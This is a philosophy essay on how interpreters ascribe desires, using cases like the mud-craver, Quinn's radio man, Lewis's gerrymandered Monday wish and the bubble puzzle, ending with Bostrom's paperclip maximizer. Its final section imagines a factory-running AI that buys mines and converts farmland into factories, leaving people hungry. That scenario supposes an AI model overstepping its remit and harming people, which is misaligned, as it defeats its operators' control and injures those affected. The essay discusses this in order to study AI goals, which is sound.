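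To see how evidence could defeat the presumption about mud, suppose a man carries a saucer of it everywhere. On the ordinary reading, he carries it for luck. He values luck at 10, thinks the mud gives him a 50% chance of luck he would otherwise not have, and values the nuisance of carrying it at −1, so the expected utility of carrying it is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. On the strange reading, he values having mud for its own sake at 5, so the expected utility is 5 − 1 = 4. The two readings predict the same behaviour so far.

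Now suppose he keeps a careful record for several years and learns that the mud makes no difference to his luck. On the ordinary reading, the expected utility of carrying it falls to −1 and he should put the saucer down, but on the strange reading it is still 4. If he keeps carrying the mud, the principle of fit favours the strange reading.

The interpreter can still ascribe an ordinary desire to the man if she supposes he began so certain of the mud's powers that several years of evidence hardly moved him. But Lewis's principles also limit which hypotheses a person can find plausible before seeing any evidence, so she avoids ascribing a strange desire only by ascribing a strange initial opinion. Lewis did not say how to weigh one against the other. If the man learns normally from evidence about everything except mud, the desire seems less strange than the opinion.

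Pautz (2021) describes Sally, a human ancestor without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Two of her inner states lie between what she sees and what she does, one working like a belief and the other like a desire. We could interpret them as the belief that there is a tomato there and the desire to eat a tomato, or as the belief that there is a chunk of mud there and the desire to eat a chunk of mud. Either pair would make sense of her reaching out. Pautz is discussing a theory by the philosopher Robert Williams, on which the tomato interpretation is right because it makes Sally as rational as possible, both structurally and substantively.

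But the mud interpretation also gives Sally a false belief about something in plain view, which is enough to reject it without any rule about desires. A proper test of such a rule would have her pass over the tomatoes and eat mud that she can see is mud. Pautz says that the best interpretation matches desires to reasons when there are no contrary dispositions in behaviour, but in this version Sally has many contrary dispositions.

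Lewis thought that departures from common-sense psychology must end somewhere. In the same paper, he allowed for a madman whose mental states have bizarre causes and effects, but wrote that sufficiently weird tales about mental states eventually "stop making sense". The madman's pain, like the paralysed man's, counts as pain because of what that state does in other people. A craving for mud that no one else has cannot be identified this way as a whole. Its parts might be, if one component of the man's state plays the role of wanting in other people and another is what they use to think about mud.

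### The man who turns on radios

Mud at least has a smell and a texture, so a listener can imagine someone liking it. In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case that lacks even that kind of appeal. He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and the state is nothing more than this disposition.

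Quinn used the radio example against the view that desires are only dispositions to act and that they give us reasons for what we do. If that view were true, someone disposed to turn on radios would have at least a slight reason to turn one on whenever doing so had no drawback. Quinn could see no such reason. The disposition might help to explain causally why the person turned on a particular radio, but in Quinn's words "it does not make the act sensible". The act would be sensible only if the person thought that turning the radio on would lead to something good or away from something bad.

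Lenman replies that Quinn examined only a single desire, whereas reasons come from large and stable patterns of desire. He describes another man who turns on a radio because he expects to enjoy the music. This man also wants to do things that bring later pleasure, thinks he would regret a joyless life, and knows that other people don't much like those who never have fun. It is much harder to say that evaluation is missing from this case, even though Lenman has mentioned only what the man wants and believes. A creature that wanted nothing except to go on eating plankton would probably never form the idea of a reason. On this view, Quinn's man seems to have no reason because Quinn described his disposition in isolation from everything else he wants.

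Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that the man has neither a reason nor a desire to turn on radios. They fill in the example so that his actions are more than reflexes. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios inside, but he will stay out if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. Yet he feels no attraction to turning them on and no discomfort at leaving them off. If he asks himself why he is doing this, he finds nothing to be said for it, and he learns that he has the disposition only by watching what he does. Smithies and Weiss hold that a person has a reason only if he could reasonably conclude on reflection that he has it, so the man has no reason to turn on radios. That alone would leave open whether he wants to, but they also think desires always provide reasons, so they conclude that he has no desire either.

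They do not require the thing wanted to be worth anything. If the man felt drawn to turning on radios for its own sake, they would say he had a desire and some reason to act on it. They say the same about Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. He has a reason to drink it, but the prospect of being sick gives him a much stronger reason not to.

A second verdict is that Quinn's man has a desire that gives him no reason. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that if doing something is silly, wanting to do it doesn't make it any less silly. Someone who agrees with Dancy can accept that the man's state gives him no reason to act and still call it a desire. A third verdict is that the man has an ordinary desire with an odd object. Functionalists who define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action must call his state a desire, and some would add that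 it gives him as much reason as any other brute preference.

Decision theory cannot settle which of the three verdicts is correct. Suppose the man will walk for up to five minutes to turn on one radio and up to ten minutes to turn on two. An interpreter can use these trade-offs to assign a utility to each radio, and she will get the same numbers whether or not she calls the state a desire.

Quinn mentioned only what happens when the man sees a radio that is off. It would help her more to know whether he ever plans ahead to pass more radios on his way to work, whether he would be satisfied if a friend turned one on for him, and whether he minds if someone turns it off again a minute later. If the answer is always no, "he wants radios to be on" predicts his behaviour badly, and he seems to have something more like a reflex with a complicated trigger. If he telephones his neighbours to ask whether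 their radios are on, the ascription explains a great deal. The man in Smithies and Weiss's version is somewhere in between, though the fact that he goes into rooms because of a belief is some evidence for the desire.

Smithies and Weiss would not accept any amount of planning as a substitute for feeling. They say that a creature with no feelings could have states that motivate it exactly as our feelings motivate us. Their account seems to imply that such a creature would want nothing, even if it spent years pursuing something with great ingenuity. This is hard to accept if the purpose of ascribing desires is to explain what creatures do, but easier if the purpose is to say what they have reason to do, which is Smithies and Weiss's main interest.

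Lewis might have declined to choose. He thought common-sense psychology was made for everyday use and had no settled answer to many puzzles philosophers invent. When it is unclear whether a simple mental description applies, he said, a subtler one usually does. We can definitely say that the man is disposed to turn on radios, that his beliefs guide him in doing so, and that he feels nothing about it. Whether this counts as "wanting" may be a question about how we use the word.

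### What a history can add

The version of charity in Lewis's 1974 paper counts against ascribing these desires to either man. We don't think anyone ought to want a saucer of mud or a world with more radios switched on, and no false belief explains why these men would. The interpreter will therefore look for another purpose. Perhaps the second man turns on radios because he is afraid of silence.

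Under the principle of humanity, the answer depends on what has happened to them. Suppose that when the second man was a boy, a flood warning on the radio saved his family, and a neighbour whose radio was off drowned. We can easily see how he might have grown up uneasy at the sight of a silent radio. But turning radios on would then relieve his unease, so this is no longer Quinn's example. The mud example changes in much the same way if the mud comes from the village the man had to leave, because he then wants a reminder of home.

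We could instead suppose that a blow to the head gave the second man his disposition, without giving him any feelings or further purposes. Grandy's interpreter, who wants errors and oddities to be explicable, now has an explanation. But Lewis asked for attitudes that we would think reasonable for someone who had lived that life, and a blow to the head does not make an attitude reasonable. The two versions of the principle of humanity therefore differ on whether knowing the cause of a desire is enough.

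### Cravings for earth and ice

Actual cravings for things like mud suggest which version is closer to our practice. Pica is the medical name for persistently eating things that are not food, such as earth, clay or chalk, and doctors also use it for compulsively chewing large amounts of ice. It is fairly common in pregnancy and iron deficiency. In parts of Africa and the southern United States, people have long dug or bought clay to eat. When an iron deficiency causes a craving for ice, taking iron often ends the craving within weeks, sometimes before the person's blood has recovered.

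These cravings often have a known cause, or at least a partial one, but the cause does not show that eating ice or clay is sensible. Ice contains almost no iron, and some clays make it harder for the body to absorb iron from food.

People could understand the cravings without knowing about iron. People who chew ice say they love the cold and the crunch. People who eat earth praise its taste and its smell, which some compare to the ground after rain. Others take clay to settle their stomachs. These are desirability characterisations of the kind Anscombe asked for, and even someone who has never wanted to eat clay can understand liking a taste.

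Ice may also relieve the people who crave it in a way they could not have named. In a small experiment published in 2014, Melissa Hunt and colleagues gave people either ice or water and then tested their attention. The ice improved the performance of people with iron-deficiency anaemia, who are often tired and slow, but made no difference to healthy people. If this result is right, ice makes these patients more alert, and alertness is one of the forms of good.

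Taste and relief therefore seem to do more than the cause to make pica intelligible. We can check this with a case that lacks them. If a neurologist found the injury that makes Quinn's man turn on radios, we would know why he does it, but we would be more inclined than before to say that something makes him do it and less inclined to say that he wants to. Pautz's version of interpretationism accounts for this difference. He suggests that pleasures, pains and other feelings give people reasons to want things, and that the best interpretation ascribes desires that are reasonable given those feelings. A woman who enjoys clay has a reason to want it, whereas Quinn's man has no such reason to turn on radios. Her enjoyment is one more fact about her mind, so the radical interpreter cannot take it for granted and has to ascribe it together with the desire.

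But taste and relief may not be necessary. A woman might dislike the taste of clay and feel no better after eating it, yet save up to buy it, hide a supply at home and lie to her doctor about it. We would struggle to see what she gets out of it, but if we denied that she wanted to eat clay, we could not explain the saving, hiding or lying. It is more plausible that she has a desire we don't understand, which is what we should expect if Lewis's limit is only a presumption.

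Pica does little to explain the desire of Anscombe's man. Enjoying the taste of earth would explain wanting to eat mud, but he wants only to have a saucer of it.

### Wanting things without thinking them good

Other philosophers reject the guise of the good altogether. David Velleman argued in 1992 that to desire something is to regard it as something to bring about, and that this is different from judging it good. Beliefs aim at what is true, but in his view desires aim only at what is attainable. He thought the guise of the good could not make sense of real perversity. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil, be thou my good". If this means Satan now thinks evil is good and pursues it for that reason, he means well and is mistaken about what is good. A man in despair may also want to do something because he thinks it is bad.

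Anscombe had discussed Satan too, and she thought he could say what was good about evil. By choosing it he keeps his liberty, because his will submits to nobody. Defenders of the guise of the good can say something similar about the man in despair, who may see some good in defiance or in punishing himself. But they might then be able to say it about everyone. If refusing to submit is a form of good, then perhaps the man who wants a saucer of mud sees good in refusing to explain himself to philosophers. An interpreter who may always invent a good of this kind will never find a counterexample, just as one who may always divide outcomes more finely will never find a circle of preferences. She needs evidence that defiance matters to the man elsewhere in his life.

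Kieran Setiya's criticism, in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), is about action. Anscombe thought that when people act intentionally, they can usually say why. Setiya accepts something close to this, but he denies that the answer has to present the action as good. A man who slams a door can say that he did it because his brother laughed at him, and add that this didn't justify it. He knows what moved him, and for Setiya that is enough for him to have acted for a reason.

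If Velleman and Setiya are right, an agent can want things and act on reasons without seeing anything good in what he wants or does. That would remove Anscombe's ground for calling the request for mud nonsense, but not Lewis's presumption, which concerns the contents an interpreter should prefer to ascribe, whatever the agent thinks of them. An interpreter needs some such preference because behaviour alone doesn't settle even what a losing chess player is trying to do. But she could base it on what people generally want, as Lenman's view suggests, rather than on what is good.

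### Eccentrics described in detail

Sharon Street defended strange desires in 2009 by describing complete characters who have them. She started from Derek Parfit's imagined hedonist, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts that he would schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday for this reason. Her other examples include a Caligula who cares above all about making others suffer, a man devoted to counting blades of grass, and another to clasping his hands. She calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. Their values fit together perfectly, and they have made no mistake about the facts or about what follows from their values.

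Street argued that such people seem impossible mainly because we hear so little about them. We imagine an ordinary person and add one peculiar wish, which clashes with everything else an ordinary person cares about. She thought we can conceive of the eccentric well enough once someone describes the rest of his life so that nothing clashes.

The man who counts grass comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls thought we would be surprised to meet him and would first try other explanations, such as that he fears other people and counts grass to avoid them. But if it really is his nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, Rawls accepted that a good life for him would be arranged around it.

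An interpreter could test the explanation Rawls suggested by offering the man a choice between an empty library and a lawn full of picnickers. If he wants to avoid people, he should choose the library. If he chooses the lawn, counts the blades of grass around the picnickers and comes back the next day to check his total, the explanation fails. She might also learn that he turns down better-paid work in cities with few parks, and that he is miserable for a week after somebody mows. The more such details she learns, the harder it is to find an ordinary desire that fits them.

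If Street tells us only that the man values counting grass above everything and that his other values agree, she has described him using the very attitudes whose possibility is in question. So to refute the claim that nobody could want such a thing, a defender of the eccentrics has to start from physical facts, as the interpreter does with Karl, and show that every more ordinary interpretation fits those facts less well. It also matters whether the man enjoys counting. If he does, as in Rawls's version, his desire is no more mysterious than a taste for clay. If he felt nothing while counting, he would be much closer to Quinn's man with the radios.

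Street used the eccentrics to argue that if there are truths about what matters that do not depend on what anyone cares about, we have no reason to think we recognise them better than the eccentrics do, and we have probably lost a kind of lottery. In reply, *moral lottery* (2011) objects that we know every ticket in a real lottery has the same chance, but nothing requires us to give every possible system of values the same chance of being correct. Both sides can assume that the eccentrics have the values Street describes, and they disagree about whether those values are mistaken.

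Defenders of charity therefore have to show not only that counting grass is a waste of a life, but that this makes it less true that the man wants to do it. They could do this by finding a more sensible desire that explains his behavior equally well, but after enough visits to the crowded lawn there may not be one. Or they could say that someone with such a worthless aim has no desires at all, which is hard to believe of a man who pays his rent by solving mathematical problems.

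## A wish for long life with an exception for Mondays

We can state the odd aim of the man who counts grass in a few words, but the wish for a long life with an exception for people born on a Monday takes longer to state. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, described it as a basic desire to have a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to have a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

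If a man born on a Monday had this desire, people would soon notice. He would be just as happy to die after 2,000 weeks, at 38, as after 4,000, at 76, and would mind only if he died after an odd number of weeks, such as 3,999. But suppose Nora was born on a Tuesday, exercises, and sees her doctor every year. She may simply want a long life, or she may have Lewis's gerrymandered desire, which a long life would equally satisfy because she was born on a Tuesday.

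An interpreter could ask what Nora would do if she learned that the hospital had recorded the wrong day and she was really born on a Monday. If she would keep exercising as before, that counts against her having the gerrymandered desire. But the interpreter can still attribute it to her by supposing that she wouldn't believe the hospital. If she would then write "Monday" on forms, the interpreter can suppose that she enjoys filling in forms wrongly. Each supposition makes Nora seem stranger, but the interpretation still fits her behavior.

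### Green, grue and natural properties

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about belief in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". On one common version, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. When a jeweller says that all emeralds are green, we take her to believe that they are all green, not that they are all grue. If they were all grue, any emerald not examined before 2100 would be blue. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, uses a version of grue that differs from green only in objects that neither the speaker nor her listeners could have come across, which makes it even harder to find anything in her behaviour to suggest that she means green rather than grue.

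Lewis's solution was to say that some properties are more natural than others. He used the word "property" for any class of possible things, however miscellaneous. In this sense any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property does not make things alike. Lewis called a small minority of properties natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties give things their causal powers. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural, being metallic is less so, and being grue is hardly natural at all. In *Representational Scepticism*, Williams (2016) explains that a property ranks as more natural the closer its definition is to the properties that appear in microphysics.

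Natural properties are more eligible than less natural ones to be what someone believes or wants. Lewis extended this to particular things. A child may want to stroke Bruce the cat, but is unlikely to want to stroke the cat-shaped chunk of air and carpet that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is more eligible because the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly at his boundary but not at the chunk's.

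Eligibility creates only a presumption in favour of the more natural interpretation. Lewis illustrated this with Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some large limit. If a pupil has only ever worked with small numbers, her answers don't show whether she is adding or quadding. Lewis thought she intends to add, because addition is more natural and is therefore the default interpretation. She could intend to quadd, but that would take a special effort, such as explicitly deciding to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow. Nora could likewise have the gerrymandered desire. If she announced it and began to plan for an even number of weeks when she heard from the hospital, the ordinary interpretation would no longer fit her.

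Lewis thought that a content's naturalness is part of what makes it the content of someone's desire. He did not mean that psychologists have found that people mostly want natural things, or that interpreters should take a chance and assume they do. He argued that if all contents were equally eligible, there would be too little to settle what anyone wants.

### How misreadings can compensate for each other

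His argument starts from the principle of fit, which concerns only what a person would do after receiving any given evidence. Two possible worlds are equivalent for Nora if she receives the same evidence and does the same things in both. An interpreter cannot use fit to determine which of two equivalent worlds Nora thinks more likely or would rather live in. So the interpreter can start with a sensible reading, swap the probabilities and values it gives the two worlds, and still satisfy fit.

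Suppose Nora can send money to a charity in a distant country. The money will feed hungry people if the charity is honest, but go to a gang that robs them if it is crooked. Nothing Nora will ever see or hear depends on whether the charity is honest. She sends the money, and we can interpret her reasons in two ways.

| World | Probability, kind reading | Value, kind reading | Probability, cruel reading | Value, cruel reading |
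|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sends money, honest charity | 0.4 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 |
| 2. Sends money, crooked charity | 0.1 | −10 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 3. Keeps money, honest charity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4. Keeps money, crooked charity | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

On the kind reading, Nora wants to help and thinks the charity is probably honest. By Jeffrey's rule, the value of sending the money is (0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 10)/0.5, which is 6. On the cruel reading, she wants to do harm and thinks the charity is probably crooked. The value of sending the money is then (−0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5, which is also 6. Keeping it is worth 1 on both readings, so she should send it either way. She says she hopes to feed the hungry, but this doesn't show which reading is right, because the interpreter has to work out what she means by her words from the same beliefs and desires.

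Both readings of Karl's bet in the earlier example gave him the same ranking of the worlds, but the readings of Nora differ on whether she prefers world 1 to world 2. This is because Davidson's interpreter knew which of any two sentences Karl would rather have true, whereas Lewis's interpreter knows only what Nora would do given her evidence. Nora can choose whether to send the money but not whether the charity is honest.

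Williams found a gap in the argument. Under causal decision theory, which Lewis himself preferred, swapping two equivalent worlds, as he suggested, does not always preserve fit. Jeffrey's rule treats an action as evidence about which world one is in. Causal decision theory instead calculates an action's value from how likely each background state of the world is, regardless of what one does, and what the action would bring about in each state. Suppose the interpreter starts from the kind reading and swaps only worlds 1 and 2. The probability that the charity is honest becomes 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Sending the money is then worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and Nora ought to keep it. Williams also describes a repair, which is to swap whole background states instead of single worlds. The cruel reading in the table does this, since it swaps worlds 3 and 4 as well. The probability of an honest charity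 is then 0.2, and sending the money is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6, as before.

### The bubble puzzle

Williams uses this kind of argument to construct what he calls the bubble puzzle. He imagines Karl looking at a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. Karl hits the near end, and the notes fly up where he can catch them. We would say that he wants to be rich and thinks hitting the seesaw will help. On another reading, Karl thinks that things behave normally only in a bubble a few hundred miles across, with something quite different outside, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. This reading explains equally well why he hits the seesaw.

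To show that such a reading is always available, Williams sorts possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if no evidence Karl could receive and no action he could take distinguishes them. Every possible piece of evidence and every action therefore consists of whole cells, so the probability and value of an action depend only on the probabilities and values of its cells. When Karl learns something, he rules out some cells and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion, but the worlds within each remaining cell keep their relative probabilities. So if two interpretations give each cell the same probability and the same value, they predict the same choices whatever Karl learns. The result still holds if experience makes Karl more confident of things but never certain.

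The interpreter can therefore assign probabilities and values inside the cells however she likes. She can give all of a cell's probability to a world with only empty space outside the bubble. She can also leave the probabilities and values inside each cell undefined, in which case Karl has no opinions about anything beyond his surroundings and does not care about anything there. He may seem to worry about a war on another continent, but on this reading he does not distinguish between a world with the war and a world with only the reports of it.

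The same freedom allows a version of the Monday wish. In one cell, Nora's records say she was born on a Tuesday, and she lives for a long time and an odd number of weeks. She thinks it 90% likely that the records are right and 10% likely that she was born on a Monday and nobody will ever find out. If she just wants a long life, both possibilities are worth 10 to her. An interpreter could instead assign them values of 11 and 1. The average is still 10 (0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1), so by Jeffrey's rule her choices will be the same. On this reading, Nora makes an exception for Monday births that no one could discover, and the interpreter doesn't have to ascribe any odd beliefs to her.

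The representation theorems don't rule out such readings, because they assume preferences among far more propositions than anyone can act on. Williams points out, for example, that we can't choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as perceiving and acting. For someone in a windowless room, it may end at the walls. If a stargazer directly perceives the stars, it is enormous, though still limited. If people directly perceive only their own sensations, it contains only their own minds. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley would not have been troubled by this, because he thought ordinary objects are made of ideas, so there is nothing outside the mind for us to fail to think about. Williams prefers to look for further constraints on interpretation.

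### Why coherence is not enough

On the bubble reading, Karl's beliefs are consistent, he revises them properly, and he does what serves his desires. If interpretation required only this structural rationality, nothing would count against the reading. Williams objects that Karl has no reason to believe that the world turns strange a few hundred miles away, and concludes that an interpreter has to consider substantive rationality too. In Williams (2021), *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a summary of his book of the same name, he says that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational.

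He applies this to beliefs and desires, but not to perceptions and intentions. He first explains the contents of perceptions and intentions by their biological function, as in the earlier frog example. A state of someone's visual system can represent a round thing because its function is to occur when a round thing is there. The interpreter then looks for the beliefs and desires that would make the person's intentions most reasonable, given what she perceives.

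Pautz's review *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams* shows how this works for desires. An enemy throws a rock at Sally, the ancestor without language, and she jumps aside. We would say that she sees the rock coming and doesn't want it to hit her. Someone could instead say that she believes the rock is flying away from her, wants it to hit her, and thinks that jumping aside will magically turn it round. This also explains the jump, but it gives Sally two beliefs and a desire for pain that she has no reason to have, so it is false on Williams's theory.

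Pautz asks what makes the desire for pain unreasonable, since Williams says much more about reasons for belief than about reasons for desire. Pautz suggests that feelings provide reasons for desire, which works well for Sally because the rock would hurt. It does less to explain the Monday wish, because a long life need not feel different to someone born on a Monday. Williams could say more directly that being born on a Monday is no reason to want a different kind of life. That would be close to Hurley's view that values limit which distinctions an interpreter may use.

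### Objections from Chalmers and Pautz

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers thinks Williams can solve the bubble puzzle with materials he already has. Suppose Karl can see for 100 metres and sees two posts one metre apart. If his thoughts can get the idea of being one metre apart from his perceptions, he can string together 200 such distances and think about something 200 metres away. He can then have definite beliefs about what is outside the bubble, and the interpreter doesn't have to ask which beliefs are reasonable.

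Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, replies that this assumes perception represents ordinary distance. Another relation holds between the same things as ordinary distance inside the bubble, but between different things outside it. Whenever two posts one metre apart caused a perception in Karl, they also stood in this other relation, so it is hard to say that the perception's function is to detect one rather than the other. We can even make the bubble big enough to include everything Karl's ancestors perceived. This is the grue problem applied to distance instead of colour. Chalmers might solve it with a richer theory of perception, but the function of a perceptual state does not seem to be enough by itself.

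Chalmers also doubts that being reasonable in Williams's sense has anything to do with having beliefs and desires. He says we can easily imagine completely amoral agents, and easily interpret them when we meet them. It is only a little harder to imagine someone who expects the future to be unlike the past. But it is much harder to imagine someone who gets even the simplest deductions wrong, or who regularly chooses means that defeat her own ends. Chalmers takes this as evidence that deduction and means-end reasoning matter much more to interpretation than induction or morality.

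This is a good objection to the view that an amoral agent could not have a mind, but Williams's theory doesn't imply that view. Under the theory, the interpreter should find the most rational reading that fits the agent, and Pautz notes that even the best reading may leave some irrational desires. If a woman robs her friends whenever she can get away with it, a reading on which she cares about them will fit badly, and the interpreter can accept that she does not. But Chalmers's comparison does suggest that an agent can be intelligible without good ends, and that an interpreter should rely on such ends mainly when the agent's behaviour leaves the matter open.

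Pautz raises a problem about contents an agent seems to respond to but could not think about. He imagines that some mechanism in Sally's brain makes her scratch her head whenever there are exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand in front of her. We could explain this by saying she believes there are that many grains and wants to scratch her head when there are. Pautz thinks this would be wrong, because to her it just looks like a lot of sand. He concludes that people without a language cannot have beliefs about such large numbers.

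Williams disagrees with this conclusion. He describes a creature without language that remembers each sheep as it enters a pen, shuts the gate after the eleventh, and changes the number when its flock changes. He thinks such a creature could have beliefs about much larger numbers if its memory were much better. One can accept this and still agree with Pautz about Sally, because the number eleven helps to explain how the creature remembers, plans and adapts, while the number of grains explains only when Sally scratches her head.

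In his book, Williams also required an agent to have a separate inner state for each of its beliefs and desires. Pautz objected that an early human whose brain was a single network, with no such separate states, could surely still believe there was a tomato in front of him. Williams withdrew the requirement. He still thinks inner organisation matters, because a machine that imitated a person by looking up every response in a giant table would not have that person's beliefs and desires.

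Pautz's last question is whether Williams needs naturalness after all. Williams's explanation of why people think about green and not grue is that unnatural properties don't explain anything, so a person who used them to account for what she saw would be responding badly to her evidence. But Pautz points out that we don't use words like "plus" and "game" to explain things, and asks what is unreasonable about meaning something by "plus" that differs from addition only for numbers too large to compute. Williams suggests that we might define arithmetic in terms of logic. He has no special account of "game", and relies on whatever interpretation makes the person most rational overall.

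### How much work naturalness does

Some readers of Lewis think that naturalness matters less to his theory than his 1983 paper suggests. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, considers a woman called Mary who orders mushroom soup. She may want soup, or she may want a saucer of mud and believe that this is how to get one. The principle that people don't have a basic desire for mud counts against the second reading. Naturalness can't rule it out, because a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Because the desire for mud is not gerrymandered, the same is true of Pautz's other story about Sally, in which she picks a tomato and we might read her as wanting to eat mud.

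On another of Schwarz's readings, Mary wants mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Naturalness seems more useful against this reading, though Schwarz doubts that we need it even here. If common sense includes the principle that people don't want mud, it can also include the principle that they don't expect soup to turn into kangaroos. A desire for such soup would be even more unusual than a desire for mud. Schwarz also points out that Lewis had basically completed his theory of the mind before he began to believe in natural properties.

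A list of particular principles may cover soup and mud, but there are infinitely many gerrymandered desires, and we have never considered most of them. For example, we have no separate opinion about people who want a long life unless they were born on a Thursday in a leap year. We reject that wish for the same reason we reject the one about Mondays, which suggests that we rely on a general principle, whether about naturalness or reasons.

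Weatherson gives naturalness a larger role than Schwarz does, but an indirect one. In his view, naturalness affects what it is rational to believe, and charity requires us to interpret people as rational. He also argues that there are two kinds of naturalness. We easily generalise about colours after seeing a few examples, even though colours are not very natural in the sense that matters to physics. Being an electron is very natural in that sense, but we can't generalise about electrons so easily unless we already know that they form a natural kind. Weatherson thinks the kind of naturalness that matters for interpretation is the one that makes a belief easier to support with evidence. The jeweller has therefore seen enough emeralds to believe that they are all green, but not that they are all grue.

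Weatherson's account works better for beliefs than for basic desires. Nora doesn't need evidence to want a long life for its own sake, so a need for more evidence can't be what makes the Monday wish worse. Either naturalness in the first sense counts against the wish directly, as Lewis's paper suggests, or the wish is less reasonable to have.

A related dispute is whether Lewis ever thought that the naturalness of a possible meaning directly helps determine what a word means. Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence he did. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride later said they had decisive evidence that he did, but in *Lewis on magnetism* Schwarz was not convinced. Either way, Lewis did use eligibility to limit what people can be said to want.

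### Most coherent rankings are gerrymandered

There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten outcomes from best to worst without ties. All of them are transitive, so they are all consistent with decision theory.

Suppose the outcomes differ only in how many paperclips exist, from one to ten. "The more the better" describes one ranking, and "the fewer the better" describes another. But most rankings are more like this one, from best to worst: 7, 2, 10, 5, 1, 8, 3, 9, 6, 4. It probably has no description much shorter than the list itself. We can show that few rankings have short descriptions by counting the descriptions. If we write them as strings of zeros and ones, 22 digits are enough to give every ranking its own string. Only 4,095 strings have fewer than 12 digits, so at most 4,095 rankings, or about one in 886, can have a description that short.

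Whether a ranking has a short description depends on the language. We can choose a language by requiring its basic words to stand for Lewis's natural properties. Eligibility then counts against the great majority of rankings. An interpreter should not ascribe one of these more complex rankings to an agent if a simpler one fits equally well.

But a wish for as many paperclips as possible passes this test. "Paperclip" would take a long time to define in the language of physics, but so would "tomato", "money" and "long life", and an interpreter has to be able to say that people want those. A wish for paperclips except those made on Mondays would do worse, because it adds an exception.

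If brevity were all that mattered, the wish for paperclips might be a better ascription than the desires most people have. Nora may care about her children, her friends, comfort, fairness and variety, each for its own sake, and a full account of how she weighs them would be very long. We don't conclude that she really wants paperclips, because she does so little to get them. But if an agent spent all its time making paperclips, eligibility would give us no reason to look for another account of what it wanted.

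The objection to paperclips must therefore be that they are not worth wanting for their own sake. Lewis's presumption against mud is one such objection, and Williams can make a similar one if he says that nobody has a reason to want paperclips except as a means to something else. Even then, it is unclear which agents the objection applies to. Williams says that to interpret an alien mind we would need an account of what is rational for aliens, or one that assumes nothing about the kind of mind it applies to, and that we have neither.

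## A machine that wants only paperclips

The best-known alien mind in writing about artificial intelligence is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a machine that cares only about how many paperclips there are. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions it alongside a machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another that only wants to calculate more digits of pi. He asks us to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small cluster and even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An extraterrestrial would be further away, but it would have evolved, so we could expect it to care about food, injury or its young. A machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build one with a simple goal like paperclips than one with human values.

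An interpretationist will first ask what makes it true that a machine wants paperclips. If charity is part of the answer, such machines may be rarer than Bostrom's examples suggest.

### An objection from charity

The objection runs as follows:

1. A system has a final goal only if the best interpretation of the system ascribes that goal to it.
2. It counts against an interpretation if it ascribes a basic desire for something that nobody has reason to want for its own sake.
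3. So a system has a bizarre final goal only if every interpretation without that goal does worse overall.
4. An interpreter can usually avoid the bizarre goal, either by ascribing an ordinary desire and some odd beliefs or by denying that the system wants anything.
5. So bizarre final goals are harder to have than the orthogonality thesis suggests.

No published author seems to have made this argument against the orthogonality thesis. Its premises come from philosophers who were mostly writing about people. Step 1 applies interpretationism to machines. Step 2 draws on Davidson's "lover of the good", Lewis's presumption against ascribing a basic desire for mud, and Williams's view that the correct interpretation makes an agent as rational as possible. But Davidson and Lewis died before Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012, and Williams says that we have no account of what is rational for aliens.

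Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion that such goals are hard to have does not contradict Bostrom, who claims only that they are possible in principle. To refute him, the objector would have to show that for some large class of goals, an interpretation without the goal always does better.

### Three readings of one machine

Suppose a company builds a machine to run its paperclip factory. The machine learns quickly. When one steel supplier fails, it finds another. When steel becomes scarce, it buys a mine, and within a few years it is turning farmland into factories. An interpreter could say that the machine wants paperclips for their own sake, or that it wants people to live well and believes paperclips help them do so. She could also say that it wants nothing, and turns steel into paperclips the way a river turns mud into a delta.

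We can test the reading on which the machine wants human welfare. Say it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that more paperclips make people better off, which is a probability of 90%. It then makes ten separate observations, each three times likelier if paperclips don't help. For example, it learns that people in a town are going hungry after a factory replaced their farms. Each observation divides the odds by three, so the machine should end with odds of

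9 × (1/3)¹⁰ = 9/59,049 ≈ 0.00015 to 1

or 1 to 6,561. Suppose also that another factory would do as much good if paperclips help as it would do harm if they don't. A machine that wanted people to live well should then stop building after the third observation, when the odds are 1 to 3.

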